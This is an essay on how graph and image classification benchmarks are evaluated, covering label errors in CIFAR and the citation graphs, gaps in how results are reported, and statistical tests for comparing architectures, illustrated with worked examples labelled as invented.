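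The corresponding CIFAR-10 result is fragile because it depends on only 18 corrected images, 0.2% of the test set. Northcutt and colleagues report that the smaller network VGG-11 beats VGG-19 on these images and would beat it overall if the share of such images rose by about five percentage points. In the actual test set, errors this rare can shift a comparison by a few images at most, unless the two models' predictions on them differ greatly. CIFAR-100 has many more label errors, and a gap of half a point there, 50 images, could in principle come from faulty labels alone.

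### Faults in the citation graphs

Researchers have examined the graphs less, but they have documented both kinds of fault there too. *Dimensional Reweighting Graph Convolutional Networks* (Zou, Jia and colleagues, 2019) reports 32 duplicated papers in Cora (1.2%) and 161 in CiteSeer (4.8%). The Cora duplicates were already in the collection from which the benchmark's creators took their papers.

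Duplicates should matter little with the Planetoid split, because so few papers have training labels. If each duplicated paper has one copy elsewhere in the graph, about one test paper on Cora and three or four on CiteSeer would have a copy with a training label. A random 60/20/20 split uses far more labels, which raises the numbers to about 8 of 540 test papers on Cora and 39 of 665 on CiteSeer. If every model classified those 39 correctly because of the duplicates, every model's accuracy would be too high, much as it is on CIFAR.

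Zou and colleagues also report that the words of a paper's own label appear among its features for 42.3% of Cora papers and 61.8% of CiteSeer papers, which they call an information leak. Whether this is a fault is debatable, since an article on reinforcement learning naturally contains the words "reinforcement" and "learning", and a classifier in real use would see them too. But these words do make the task easier for models that rely on a paper's own text.

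Label errors are best documented for PubMed. In *GraphCleaner*, Li, Xiong and Hooi (2023) trained a detector on deliberately corrupted labels, then searched for papers whose labels conflict with their neighbors' labels and with a network's predictions. They conclude that at least 6.91% of PubMed's papers have a wrong or ambiguous label. For example, a study of children with insulin-dependent (type 1) diabetes is labeled as type 2. They also show individual cases from the other two graphs. A Cora paper on the simple Bayesian classifier is not labeled as probabilistic methods, and a CiteSeer paper about handwriting in virtual reality is labeled as databases.

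If 6.91% of PubMed's labels were doubtful, about 69 of the 1,000 test papers would have doubtful labels, three times the 23 papers that separate the best and worst of the ten models compiled by Luo and colleagues. So would about four of the 60 training papers. Each class has 20 labeled training papers, so one wrong label affects 5% of them, which may partly explain why PubMed scores vary so much between splits.

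When Li and colleagues removed the suspect papers, measured accuracy on PubMed rose from 86.71% to 89.11%. Part of the rise comes from the method itself, because the detector looks for papers whose labels don't match their neighbors or a network's predictions, and graph networks tend to misclassify those papers. Cleaning the data this way could even favor architectures that average over neighbors.

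The next table compares the known fault rates with the error rates of strong models, in percent. The last column gives DINOv3's error rate for the image datasets and, for the graph datasets, the error rate of the best of the ten models that Luo and colleagues compiled.

| Dataset | Duplicated examples | Wrong or doubtful labels | Errors of a strong model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.25 of test images | at least 0.54 | 0.4 |
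| CIFAR-100 | 10 of test images | at least 5.85 | 4.0 |
| Cora | 1.2 of all papers | single cases, no rate | 14.9 |
| CiteSeer | 4.8 of all papers | single cases, no rate | 26.9 |
| PubMed | no rate | at least 6.91 | 18.9 |

On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, strong models are now accurate enough that label errors limit what we can conclude from their scores. Graph models still make many more errors on Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed than the known faults in those datasets could explain.

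There is little evidence on whether these faults change how models rank on the graph datasets. Zou and colleagues removed the duplicates from Cora and CiteSeer, replaced the word lists with text embeddings (numerical summaries of meaning), and trained on all papers outside the validation and test sets. GAT still beat GCN, by 1.0 point on the cleaned Cora and 1.6 on the cleaned CiteSeer. Zou and colleagues also proposed a component that reweights the features inside a graph network. Adding it to the network ASGCN changed accuracy by −0.16 points on the original Cora and +0.04 on the cleaned one, and by +0.11 on the original CiteSeer and +0.32 on the cleaned one. The effect changes sign on Cora and about triples on CiteSeer, but each of these changes amounts to three test papers or fewer.

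## How results are reported, and what the tables leave out

Readers of a paper rarely see its training logs, search grids or discarded experiments. They see a table of accuracies. Here is an invented one of the usual kind, for a new graph network on the three citation graphs, in percent:

| | Cora | CiteSeer | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline A | 81.5 | 70.3 | 79.0 |
| Baseline B | 83.4 ± 0.8 | 72.4 ± 0.9 | 79.6 ± 0.6 |
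| New model | **83.9 ± 0.3** | **72.6 ± 0.3** | **80.1 ± 0.2** |

The text around the table would typically say that the new model outperforms the state of the art on all three datasets. Most of the information needed to judge that claim is missing from the table.

### The number after the ±

The new model looks more accurate and steadier than baseline B, but their reported spreads may not be comparable. If the new model's spread is a standard error over ten runs and baseline B's is a standard deviation, the new model's must be multiplied by √10 before the two are compared. Its standard deviation on Cora would then be 0.95, a little larger than the baseline's.

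The 0.5-point lead on Cora can mean very different things, depending on what the ± figures are and how many runs lie behind them:

| Meaning of the two ± figures | Standard error of the gap | Lead, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviations, 3 runs each | 0.49 | 1.0 |
| Standard deviations, 10 runs each | 0.27 | 1.9 |
| Standard deviations, 100 runs each | 0.09 | 5.9 |
| Standard errors | 0.85 | 0.6 |
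| Standard error for the new model, standard deviation over 10 runs for baseline B | 0.39 | 1.3 |

A lead needs to be about two standard errors to be significant, so the same printed numbers could be noise or very strong evidence, depending on the size of the standard error. Even very strong evidence doesn't account for chance in which papers ended up in the test set.

Readers also need to know what changed from run to run, and many papers don't make this clear. Podstawski found that the "10 splits" in the training script for LLM4HeG, a published method, are ten seeds on a single split. Two of the three studies Podstawski compared also compute the standard deviation by dividing by n, the number of runs, instead of n − 1. With four runs, that makes it 13% too small.

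Graph papers report standard deviations more often than they used to. Ritzert found them in 36.4% of papers from 2017 and in roughly 80% since 2022. This count is lenient, since it includes any paper that gives standard deviations for more than 30% of its results.

### The bold mark

Authors conventionally print the highest mean in bold, whatever the spread. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025) examined 347 papers from a 2023 conference on medical images. More than 80% put the best result in bold, but only 13% of the papers on classification and 10% of those on segmentation (outlining structures in an image) tested whether the differences were significant.

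For 43 classification papers that gave enough detail, they then calculated the probability that the runner-up was at least as accurate as the winner. This probability can't exceed 50%, which would mean that either method was equally likely to be better. It was above 5% in 86% of the papers and above 30% in 58%. The typical lead was one point on a test set of 500 images, and they estimate that supporting such a lead would take a test set at least eight times as large.

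The calculation depends on how many images both models classify correctly, which papers almost never report. Christodoulou and colleagues estimated this number from other datasets, and their conclusion held when they tried higher and lower values. The same reasoning applies to citation graphs. If GCN and GAT share errors to the usual extent, GAT's 1.5-point lead on Cora leaves about an 8% chance that it is no better than GCN on similar papers. With a one-point lead, the chance would be about 18%.

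Similar results turn up in other fields. *Dispelling the Mirage of Progress in Offline MARL* (2024) applied significance tests to the published tables of four papers on training several agents from recorded data, and found that many of the winning scores were not significantly higher than the runner-up's. In one paper, a method other than the proposed one was statistically tied with the best on 10 of 12 datasets. Within graph learning, *Evaluation Rigor from Graph Neural Networks to Graph Foundation Models* (Kurashkin, Tynchenko et al., 2026) reports that only two of 25 central studies formally tested the difference between methods.

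### Rows copied from other papers

In this example, Baseline A has no ± because the authors copied its scores from a paper that gave none. Copying saves computing time and avoids the risk of a poor reimplementation, but the copied scores depend on the split, features and tuning the earlier paper used. For pretrained graph models, *A Fair Evaluation of Graph Foundation Models for Node Property Prediction* reports that papers evaluate their models so differently that readers can't reliably compare the published scores.

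Ritzert measured how often papers understate baseline scores. In 67.1% of the papers, at least one score was significantly below a value that another paper had already published for the same method. Of the individual results, 16.8% were understated in this way. In 38.5% of these cases, the better value would have closed at least half of the gap between the method's reported score and the best recorded score on the dataset. On the citation graphs, the share was 26.2%.

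These figures probably overstate the neglect. Ritzert matched methods by name, but networks called GCN can differ greatly. The best of many published scores also partly reflects luck and tuning on the test set, so a careful rerun of a baseline would often score lower. However, Ritzert's automatic extraction found only about 64% of the results in a manual check, so it must have missed some better earlier scores, which makes the figures understate the neglect.

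### Missing columns and missing rows

The invented table has three datasets, and a reader can't tell whether the authors tried others. Suppose a new model is exactly as good as its main rival, so that which one leads on each dataset is a coin toss. If the authors try eight datasets, the new model has an 86% chance of leading on at least three. A table showing only three of those wins would make it look consistently better.

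The choice of datasets can change real comparisons in the same way. If Shchur and colleagues had reported only Cora and PubMed from their eight graphs, GAT would have looked better than GCN. Authors may also use only a few datasets out of habit, without hiding anything. Bazhenov, Platonov and Prokhorenkova (2025) note in *GraphLand* that researchers often evaluate graph networks on just a few citation networks.

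Tables also often leave out simple baselines. On Cornell, a small graph of web pages, Ritzert compared each paper's best method with the best published result for an MLP, a network that ignores the links between pages. The MLP was more accurate in 57.3% of the papers. A table without an MLP row can show steady progress among graph networks on a dataset where using the graph doesn't improve accuracy.

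### The tuning budget

Authors leave out tuning more often than anything else. Dodge and colleagues, in *Show Your Work* (2019), checked 50 randomly chosen papers with experiments from EMNLP 2018, a conference on language processing:

| Information in the paper | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Training, validation and test splits | 92% |
| Best hyperparameter settings | 74% |
| Code | 30% |
| Validation accuracy | 24% |
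| Distribution of scores | 10% |
| Number of hyperparameter trials | 10% |
| Range searched for each hyperparameter | 8% |

Most authors gave the winning settings, but few said how many they had tried. Dodge and colleagues point out that when the model with the larger tuning budget wins, the reason could be the model, the budget or both. A win by the model with the smaller budget is easier to interpret, because giving that model more trials won't reverse the result. New architectures usually have the larger budget, but readers can't check this for a given comparison unless the paper reports both budgets.

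Dodge and colleagues estimated the unreported tuning budgets for four models in a paper on textual entailment (deciding whether one sentence follows from another) by running random searches for each. Matching the published scores took about two trials for the simplest model and about 20 for the paper's own new model. The top-ranked model changed with the budget. The estimates depend on the search ranges Dodge and colleagues chose, and the original authors had probably tuned by hand.

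Baselines are the worst-documented part of a comparison. *Investigating Reproducibility in Deep Learning-Based Software Fault Prediction* (2024) found that 94% of articles on predicting software faults gave no search ranges for their baselines, and none gave the baselines' best settings. Undocumented baselines may still have been tuned, however. Varoquaux's *survey of machine learning experimental methods at neurips2019 and iclr2020* summarizes a questionnaire to authors at the two conferences. Most respondents said they had tuned their baselines, typically trying fewer than 50 configurations, and almost half had tuned by hand. The response rates were only 36% and 49%, and those who tuned carefully may have been more willing to answer.

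### Twenty-four published scores against cheap baselines

Podstawski tested the effect of adding the missing rows. The study covers methods that use large language models to classify nodes in graphs whose nodes contain text, such as paper abstracts. These methods take far more computation to train and run than ordinary graph networks, and papers routinely report record accuracies for them.

Podstawski recovered the splits of three recent studies, which gave 24 tasks, each a dataset with a particular split. The reference for each task was the highest average that the study reported for any method based on a language model. Podstawski compared this reference with four baselines that need little compute, tuning each automatically over 50 trials and choosing the best trial by validation accuracy alone. Three of the baselines start from TF-IDF, which describes a text by its words and gives more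 weight to rare ones. The Correct and Smooth baseline applies the error-spreading method of Huang and colleagues to the predictions of the TF-IDF classifier.

| Baseline | Median gap to the reference (points) | Within 3 points or better, of 24 tasks | Reference significantly higher, of 22 tasks | Reference significantly lower, of 22 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF with a linear classifier | 5.5 | 3 | 17 | 1 |
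| The same, with features also averaged over neighbors | 3.0 | 12 | 16 | 0 |
| Correct and Smooth | 2.3 | 15 | 12 | 1 |
| MLP on text embeddings from a frozen pretrained model, no graph | 2.8 | 12 | 10 | 1 |

The significance columns cover 22 tasks because the third study, which proposes a method called KCoT, gives no standard deviations for the other two.

Several of the gains are real. The language-model result was significantly higher than that of Correct and Smooth on 12 of the 22 tasks. The gap exceeded ten points on a graph of Reddit data, with both few and many training labels, and was between 3.4 and 4.9 points in three settings on PubMed. But on Cora and CiteSeer, Correct and Smooth came within 0.2 to 2.4 points of the language-model result in all five settings, and on a graph of Amazon products Correct and Smooth scored 3.5 points higher.

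The reference has an advantage in these comparisons because it is the best of several methods, picked by test accuracy. Podstawski did not pick baselines this way, and reports one of each kind on every task. Podstawski added that rule after seeing interim results, as the paper says. On ten tasks, the language-model result had no significant lead over Correct and Smooth, but most comparisons used only four or ten runs, and Podstawski warns against reading such results as ties.

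### What the released code shows

Podstawski also read the code released with several language-model papers. That code may not be what produced the published tables, so the problems below are risks and may not explain any particular score.

Petkar and colleagues (2026) reported that models using only the text of Cora's papers got 28.7% to 29.7% accuracy, and concluded that the citations alone were enough to solve the dataset. But their released program reads the texts and labels from two files that list the papers in different orders, so only 18.4% of papers get the correct label. When Podstawski rebuilt the loading step, a TF-IDF classifier got 29.1% with the mismatched labels, slightly below the 30.4% from always guessing the most common topic, and 80.9% with the correct ones.

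Several programs used the test set for selection. The code for LLM4HeG, for example, keeps the combination of learning rate and weight decay with the highest average test accuracy over ten seeds. In a reconstruction with three simpler networks, this added an average of 0.30 points across 15 pairs of dataset and model, and at most 0.91. The average is more than twice the 0.12 points that Fregonara and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10. Podstawski doesn't assume that the full LLM4HeG method gained as much.

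The code for another method, GNN-as-Judge, retrains a graph network on the true labels of nodes drawn from the test set, then uses the network's predictions to help train the language model. It scores the language model on 1,000 sampled test nodes but the graph networks on the whole test set, so two rows of one table could give scores for different sets of nodes.

In one block of KCoT's results, all 32 baseline scores match those in the earlier paper on a method called LLaGA. The KCoT paper says that it adopts LLaGA's settings, but Podstawski found no statement that the scores came from there. Papers that share LLaGA's PubMed split also report very different scores for the same methods. One gives 94.23% for a method called GraphGPT and another gives 81.76%, a difference of about 12.5 points. They may have used different node features, so the difference doesn't measure GraphGPT's stability,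 but it does show that a copied score can move a baseline by far more than the gains under discussion.

### Culture and incentives

Bechler-Speicher and colleagues blame a poor benchmarking culture in which researchers compare new designs with outdated baselines, tune only the new designs, and present tiny improvements as progress without asking whether they matter. Some papers that propose networks on theoretical grounds avoid comparing them against the strongest competitors. Inconsistent splits and very small datasets (one popular collection has 188 molecules) make the results even harder to interpret.

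They consider this a problem throughout machine learning but especially serious in graph learning. Their retuned baselines show that it is serious there, but they don't compare fields, and graph papers do rather well at reporting uncertainty. About 80% of them now give standard deviations, while over half of the medical imaging papers that Christodoulou and colleagues reviewed gave no measure of uncertainty.

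Bechler-Speicher and colleagues propose competitions with hidden test sets, larger datasets chosen with experts in the application, and rules on what authors may change in a baseline. A hidden test set would prevent most tuning on the test set, but it would not address unequal tuning budgets.

The way conferences judge papers encourages the habit. AISTATS, a conference on statistics and machine learning, gives reviewers examples for rating a paper's significance. Empirical gains that lack baselines or statistical rigor count as "somewhat significant" and results similar to the baselines as "not significant", so a poorly supported gain is rated above a well-supported finding of no improvement.

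NeurIPS (2026), one of the largest machine learning conferences, now accepts "negative results" as a separate paper type, but they must be surprising and change how the field approaches an important question. A new layer that ties with GCN on Cora would rarely qualify. The general guidelines are less restrictive, since they count new insights from evaluating existing methods as original work.

Selectively reporting gains also exaggerates real improvements, even if every experiment is run correctly. Suppose a modification truly adds 0.2 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10, each experiment measures the gain with a standard error of 0.3 points, and researchers publish only measured gains of at least 0.5 points. About one experiment in six meets that threshold, and the published gains average 0.66 points, more than three times the real effect.

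### What checklists ask for

Conferences have responded with checklists that authors fill in when they submit. NAACL's *Reproducibility Checklist* (2021), for a language processing conference, has items for the exact number of training runs, the range searched for each hyperparameter and a summary of the scores, such as a mean and variance. ACL Rolling Review's *ARR Responsible NLP Research checklist* builds partly on the list in *Show Your Work*. Under the NeurIPS checklist, reproduced in *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026), authors should state what varied between runs and whether an error bar is a standard deviation or a standard error. A checklist in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) also covers whether all methods had the same data and resources.

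Conferences don't strictly enforce what their checklists ask. NeurIPS rejects papers that lack the checklist before review, but NeurIPS (2022) told authors they could answer "no" if they justified it, for example because error bars would take too much computing. NeurIPS invites reviewers to use the checklist but doesn't require them to, and AISTATS requires a checklist only for the final version of an accepted paper. Disclosure also doesn't make a comparison fair, since an author can truthfully report 500 tuning trials for the new model and none for the baselines.

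### Tables as a first filter

The usual table can reasonably be defended as a preliminary result. Repeating every search over many splits takes a lot of compute, and most new designs don't warrant it. A quick run on Cora shows whether a design works at all, and others can study the promising ones more carefully. Dodge and colleagues credit shared test sets and public leaderboards with limiting the replication problems seen in psychology and medicine. Ritzert found understated baselines less often on a group of graph benchmarks that has had its own leaderboard for years, probably because authors can easily look up the best scores.

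The defense works for large differences. A table is enough to show that GCN beats a network that ignores the citations by 26 points, and most of the objections above could not explain away Podstawski's ten-point gaps on Reddit. The defense is much weaker for a lead of half a point, because accepting whatever has the highest mean lets through about half of the designs that are exactly as good as the model they are compared with. It also depends on somebody doing the careful study afterward, and authors often copy the first table into the next paper instead.

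## How to test whether an architecture is better

A trustworthy comparison requires steps done in a fixed order, each of which rules out one way an accuracy gap can arise without a better architecture. Existing statistical methods are enough for this.

### The comparison in order

1. State the claim. It should name the new component, the kind of data, the baseline and the smallest gain that would matter. "Attention over neighbors adds at least half a point on citation graphs with 20 labels per class" can turn out false. "Our network outperforms the state of the art" hardly can, because it leaves open which baselines and datasets count. The claim also determines what goes into the baseline. If the claim concerns attention, the baseline should have the same width, normalization and residual connections as the new model.
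2. Fix the training recipe and the tuning budget for all models before running anything. Either every model gets the same recipe, or each gets its own after an equally long search. Training both architectures with both recipes shows whether that choice matters.
3. Choose hyperparameters and checkpoints on validation data only. With random splits, set some test papers aside before any tuning, as Klicpera and colleagues did.
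4. Vary splits and seeds together, with a new split and a new seed for each run. Ten splits with one seed each give a more precise average than two splits with five seeds each, because extra seeds do nothing about the luck of the split.
5. Pair the runs, so that both models train and test on the same split each time.
6. Report the average difference with an interval, not two averages with separate error bars.
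7. Remove the new component, keep everything else, retune and run again on the same splits. If the gain stays, the component did not cause it.

Pairing works mainly through the shared data. Giving two networks the same seed does much less, because tiny differences between runs grow during training.

### Ten splits, worked through

Here are invented results, in percent, for a network with a new graph layer on Cora. Each random split has 140 training, 500 validation and 1,000 test papers. The third network uses the baseline's layer but keeps the new network's other changes, such as its normalization.

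| Split | Baseline | New network | New network without the layer | New minus baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.4 | 83.8 | 82.7 | +1.4 |
| 2 | 79.8 | 81.9 | 80.4 | +2.1 |
| 3 | 82.2 | 81.9 | 81.7 | −0.3 |
| 4 | 79.5 | 80.5 | 79.6 | +1.0 |
| 5 | 83.3 | 83.9 | 83.6 | +0.6 |
| 6 | 81.2 | 80.5 | 80.9 | −0.7 |
| 7 | 80.9 | 83.2 | 81.4 | +2.3 |
| 8 | 83.0 | 83.8 | 83.3 | +0.8 |
| 9 | 80.1 | 82.0 | 80.6 | +1.9 |
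| 10 | 82.6 | 83.5 | 82.8 | +0.9 |
| Mean | 81.5 | 82.5 | 81.7 | +1.0 |
| Standard deviation | 1.39 | 1.32 | 1.35 | 0.98 |

The paired t-test uses only the last column. If *d̄* is the mean of the differences, *s* their standard deviation and *J* the number of pairs, the test statistic is

*t* = *d̄* / (*s*/√*J*)

The standard error is 0.98/√10, or 0.31 points, so *t* is 3.2. With ten pairs, a value that far from zero has a probability of about 1% if the true difference is zero. The 95% interval is *d̄* plus or minus 2.26 standard errors, or 0.3 to 1.7 points. (For large samples the multiplier would be 1.96. It is larger here because ten differences give only a rough estimate of *s*.)

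An unpaired test uses the spread of both accuracy columns. It gives a standard error of 0.61 points and a p-value of 0.12, so it would not show a gain on the same data. The variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice their covariance. The covariance is large here because a hard split lowers both scores, so the paired test has a smaller standard error.

The ablation supports the claim about the layer. Putting the baseline's layer back removes 0.8 points of the 1.0-point gain (standard error 0.21, p = 0.005). The other changes account for the remaining 0.2 points, with an interval of −0.05 to 0.45, so they may have no effect.

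### Splits that overlap

The t-test assumes that the ten differences are independent. But two random test sets of 1,000 papers from the 2,708 in Cora share about 370 papers on average. Because the splits overlap, the differences vary less than they would across ten separate graphs, and the standard error comes out too small.

Nadeau and Bengio, in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, derived a correction. Suppose that any two of the differences have correlation *ρ*. Then an unbiased estimate of the variance of their mean is

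(1/*J* + *ρ*/(1 − *ρ*)) × *s*²

instead of *s*²/*J*. Nobody knows *ρ*, so Nadeau and Bengio approximate it. They suppose that the error on a test example depends on the example and on the size of the training set, but not on which examples the training set contains. The correlation is then the share of the data that goes into the test set. With *n*₁ training and *n*₂ test examples, the variance becomes

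(1/*J* + *n*₂/*n*₁) × *s*²

One experiment checked the correction by comparing a decision tree with a nearest-neighbor classifier on 500 small samples of a letter-recognition dataset. The uncorrected test's false positive rate was far above the intended 10%. The corrected test's rate was about 10% or slightly below when the training set was much larger than the test set.

The training set is usually five or ten times as large as the test set, and with ten splits the correction then multiplies the standard error by 1.7 or 1.4, respectively. Cora has 140 training papers and 1,000 test papers, so *n*₂/*n*₁ is 7.1 and the correction for ten splits multiplies the standard error by 8.5. In the worked example, this raises the standard error to 2.6 points, so a gain would have to be about six points or more to be significant.

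That correction is too large for two reasons. First, the formula assumes that the training and test sets make up the whole dataset, but 1,568 Cora papers are in neither. Using the real overlap of 37% gives a standard error of 0.81 points and a p-value of 0.25. Second, with so few labels, accuracy depends heavily on which papers are labeled, so the true correlation is probably lower than the overlap suggests. However, Nadeau and Bengio assume independent examples, and papers that cite each other are not independent. The standard error in this example is probably between 0.31 and 0.81 points, which leaves the one-point gain uncertain.

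The right standard error depends on the claim. Given this one graph, the ten splits are independent random draws, so the ordinary t-test is valid for testing whether the new network is better on average over random splits of Cora. The correction matters for a claim about similar papers outside Cora. More splits help only a little with that broader claim, because they shrink 1/*J* but not the term the correction adds. In Nadeau and Bengio's simulations, going beyond 15 splits barely improved the test's ability to find real differences.

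### How often the new model wins

Bouthillier and colleagues prefer to ask how often the new model A beats the baseline B in a paired run. They estimate the probability of outperforming, P(A > B), as the share of pairs in which A scores higher, and put a bootstrap interval around it by resampling the pairs with replacement. They then set two conditions:

- The lower end of the interval must be above 0.5. Otherwise the result could be noise.
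- The upper end must be above 0.75. Otherwise the gain is too small to matter, even if it is real.

In the worked example, the new network wins 8 of 10 pairs, so the estimate is 0.8. The interval runs from 0.5 to 1.0 and just fails the first condition. With 24 wins in 30 pairs, the interval would run from about 0.63 to 0.93 and meet both conditions. Counting wins ignores their size, so it needs more pairs than the t-test.

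The threshold of 0.75 is a convention. If the two models' scores vary independently, each with standard deviation *σ*, a win rate of 75% corresponds to a true gain of about 0.95*σ*. On CIFAR-10, with a standard deviation of 0.25 points, that is 0.24 points.

Bouthillier and colleagues used the variation they had measured in five tasks to simulate three ways of deciding whether one algorithm is better than another. In two of them, a gain counts only if it exceeds about 2*σ*, a threshold they chose to match the average published improvement.

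| Criterion | False alarms | Real improvements missed |
|---|---|---|
| One run of each model | about 10% | about 75% |
| Difference between averages of 50 runs | under 5% | about 90% |
| P(A > B) over 50 runs | about 5% | about 30% |

Averaging over runs makes a fixed threshold stricter, because real gains smaller than the threshold are less likely to exceed it by chance. A t-test avoids this by scaling the threshold with the standard error.

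### Three seeds and a strict rule

Du's protocol, from November 2025, is for researchers who can do only a few training runs. They train the baseline and the variant with the same seeds, then compute a bias- and skew-adjusted bootstrap interval for the differences and run a permutation test that flips the signs of the differences. A gain counts as significant only if the interval lies above zero and the p-value is below 0.05.

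Du tried this with three seeds on six small training changes. CIFAR-10N is CIFAR-10 with training labels from error-prone human annotators, and AG News is a set of news articles to classify by topic.

| Dataset and change | Mean gain (points) | Bootstrap interval | p-value, permutation test | p-value, unpaired t-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, label smoothing | 1.82 | 0.37 to 2.62 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
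| CIFAR-10, smoothing and augmentation | 0.93 | 0.32 to 1.47 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| CIFAR-10N, label smoothing | 1.02 | −1.26 to 2.25 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| CIFAR-10N, smoothing and augmentation | 0.93 | 0.35 to 1.41 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| AG News, label smoothing | 0.64 | 0.46 to 0.79 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| AG News, smoothing and word dropout | 1.03 | 0.76 to 1.20 | 0.24 | 0.003 |

None of the six gains passed the permutation test, but none could have, because the test's p-value can't go much below 0.25 with three seeds. The result is therefore no evidence that the gains were noise, and the last one probably wasn't.

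With three runs, the interval half of the rule is too lenient and the other half is too strict. An interval made by resampling three differences cannot extend below the smallest of them, so it lies above zero whenever all three are positive. When there is no real gain, all three are positive one time in eight. Du's check for false alarms could not reveal this because it compared a network with an identical copy trained with the same seeds, so every difference was exactly zero. The protocol is a reasonable way to limit claims from three runs, but more runs are needed to distinguish a small gain from none.

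### Several datasets and many comparisons

A paper that compares four models on three datasets makes 18 pairwise comparisons. If all the models were equally good and the comparisons independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 60%. To account for this, Holm's correction sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest and multiplies the first by *m*, the second by *m* − 1 and so on. If an adjusted value is smaller than the one before it, it is raised to match. The three comparisons in the worked example have p-values of 0.005, 0.01 and 0.11, which become about 0.014, 0.02 and 0.11.

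For a verdict across datasets, researchers often use ranks, because accuracies on different datasets aren't comparable. The Friedman test ranks *k* models on each of *N* datasets and averages each model's ranks into *r̄*. It then checks whether the averages differ more than chance allows:

χ² = 12*N*/(*k*(*k* + 1)) × [Σ *r̄*² − *k*(*k* + 1)²/4]

The Nemenyi test then compares pairs. Two models differ significantly if their average ranks are further apart than the critical difference

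CD = *q* × √(*k*(*k* + 1)/(6*N*))

where *q* depends on the number of models and is 2.57 for four models at the 5% level.

da Costa and Modenesi (2026), in *GraphNetz*, built a software package that produces these tests by default. They ran GCN, GAT, GraphSAGE and a graph transformer with ten seeds on ten very different tasks, from classifying Cora papers to predicting missing links in a road network. The average ranks were 2.10 for GraphSAGE, 2.40 for GCN, 2.60 for the transformer and 2.90 for GAT. The largest gap is 0.80, well below the critical difference of 1.48, and the Friedman test gives a p-value of 0.56.

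This doesn't show that the four are equally good. With ten datasets, the test can detect only large gaps in rank, and detecting a gap of 0.80 would take 35. Ranks also ignore the size of differences. On a network of internet providers, GCN scored an AUROC of 0.967 and GAT 0.652, but that gap counts for only a few places in one ranking. Some ranks are probably noise. After four epochs of training on handwritten digits turned into graphs, the four models got 10% to 14% right, barely above guessing.

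When four models are compared on Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed, the critical difference in average rank is 2.71, and the largest possible gap is 3. The test can therefore separate two models only if one comes first on all three datasets and the other comes last on all three. Bouthillier and colleagues consider such rank tests hardly usable with three to five datasets. They point to a rule by Dror and colleagues that a method should be accepted only if it improves on every dataset, after correction for multiple comparisons.

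da Costa and Modenesi also compared the models separately on the three citation graphs. After Holm's correction within each graph, 10 of the 18 differences were significant. GCN beat GAT by 1.8 points on Cora, 4.3 on CiteSeer and 2.7 on PubMed, each with an adjusted p-value below 0.001. Yet Veličković and colleagues had found GAT ahead by 1.5 points on Cora, on the same split and over 100 runs. Seeds can't explain two such clear results in opposite directions. Training is the likely cause, since da Costa and Modenesi gave every model the same untuned settings and 100 epochs. The tests measured reliably which model does better under that recipe, and no p-value can correct for a recipe that suits one of them.

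### A half-point gain that held up

*LESS* (Gandhi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives a good example of evidence for a small gain on CIFAR-10. Its architecture search method, also called LESS, trains one large network that contains all the candidates, then scores each candidate with the shared weights. The method adds six short training updates before each scoring. The researchers searched a public collection of 15,625 small networks with recorded accuracies after full training, so they could look up the accuracy of whichever network a search returned.

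The control was the same search without the six updates, and both searches in a pair started from the same partly trained network. The main experiment is therefore also an ablation.

| Seeds | Mean validation gain (points) | 95% interval | Pairs won | p-value, sign test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 16 | 0.53 | 0.09 to 0.97 | 11 of 16 | 0.21 |
| Next 8 | 0.67 | 0.20 to 1.15 | 8 of 8 | 0.008 |
| All 24 | 0.58 | 0.26 to 0.89 | 19 of 24 | 0.007 |

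Average accuracy on the test images rose by 0.50 points, from 92.69% to 93.19%. A paired t-test on the 24 published pairs of test scores gives an interval of 0.23 to 0.77 points for this gain. The new version scores higher in 19 of the 24 pairs, or 79%, which is above the 75% threshold.

Testing at 16 seeds and, if the result is inconclusive, again at 24 raises the chance of a false alarm from 5% to about 8%. Here the updates also do better on the eight new seeds alone, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the pooled figure.

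Pairing the validation scores lowered the standard error by only about a tenth, because the 24 pairs had a correlation of about 0.2, even with the shared starting point. Most of the precision came from running many seeds, which was feasible because each search took about seven minutes.

The result shows only that the updates help this search return better networks on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, varying the number of updates from zero to eight changed average validation accuracy over eight seeds by less than 0.4 points, with no clear pattern. LESS also does worse than a plain random search that relies on full training, which averages 93.70% on the same CIFAR-10 collection, though LESS is meant to use much less compute.

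### What a test leaves open

With enough runs, any true difference, however small, becomes statistically significant. If two CIFAR-10 networks truly differ by 0.1 points and each is trained with 100 seeds, the standard error of the gap is 0.035 points and the p-value will typically be about 0.005. Yet the better network classifies only ten more test images correctly on average, and it would score higher in only about 61% of comparisons between single runs. Bouthillier and colleagues' second condition is meant to catch such cases.

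A p-value above 0.05 doesn't show that two models are equal. To support equality, researchers have to choose a margin beforehand and show that the whole confidence interval for the difference in accuracy lies inside it. In the worked example, the interval for the difference between the network without the new layer and the baseline is −0.05 to 0.45 points. With a margin of half a point, the two are equivalent on average over splits of Cora. The unpaired test of the full gain, with a p-value of 0.12, doesn't show equivalence.

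Strict rules also hide real gains. If every comparison on Cora had to pass a test using the corrected standard error, nearly all improvements of one or two points would fail, including the real ones. Several real improvements of that size could add up to a much better network. A paper can reasonably report such a gain as unproven and give its confidence interval, so that later studies can combine it with their own results.

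The most practical objection to tuning every run separately is the computing time. In the study by Fregonara and colleagues, 30 separately tuned runs took about 200 GPU hours per model on each benchmark. Comparing two models this way on one benchmark would occupy a GPU for about 17 days, and these are small benchmarks. Tuning once and varying everything else between runs avoids most of that computation. On Cora, a GCN trains in seconds, so computing time is a poor reason to use only one split and three seeds.

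### Larger benchmarks and equal parameter counts

A larger test set makes small accuracy gaps easier to detect, and enlarging PubMed's takes almost no extra effort. Also testing on the 18,157 papers that the Planetoid split leaves unused would lower the smallest reliably detectable gap from about 3.2 points to about 0.7. Cora has too few papers for this to help much.

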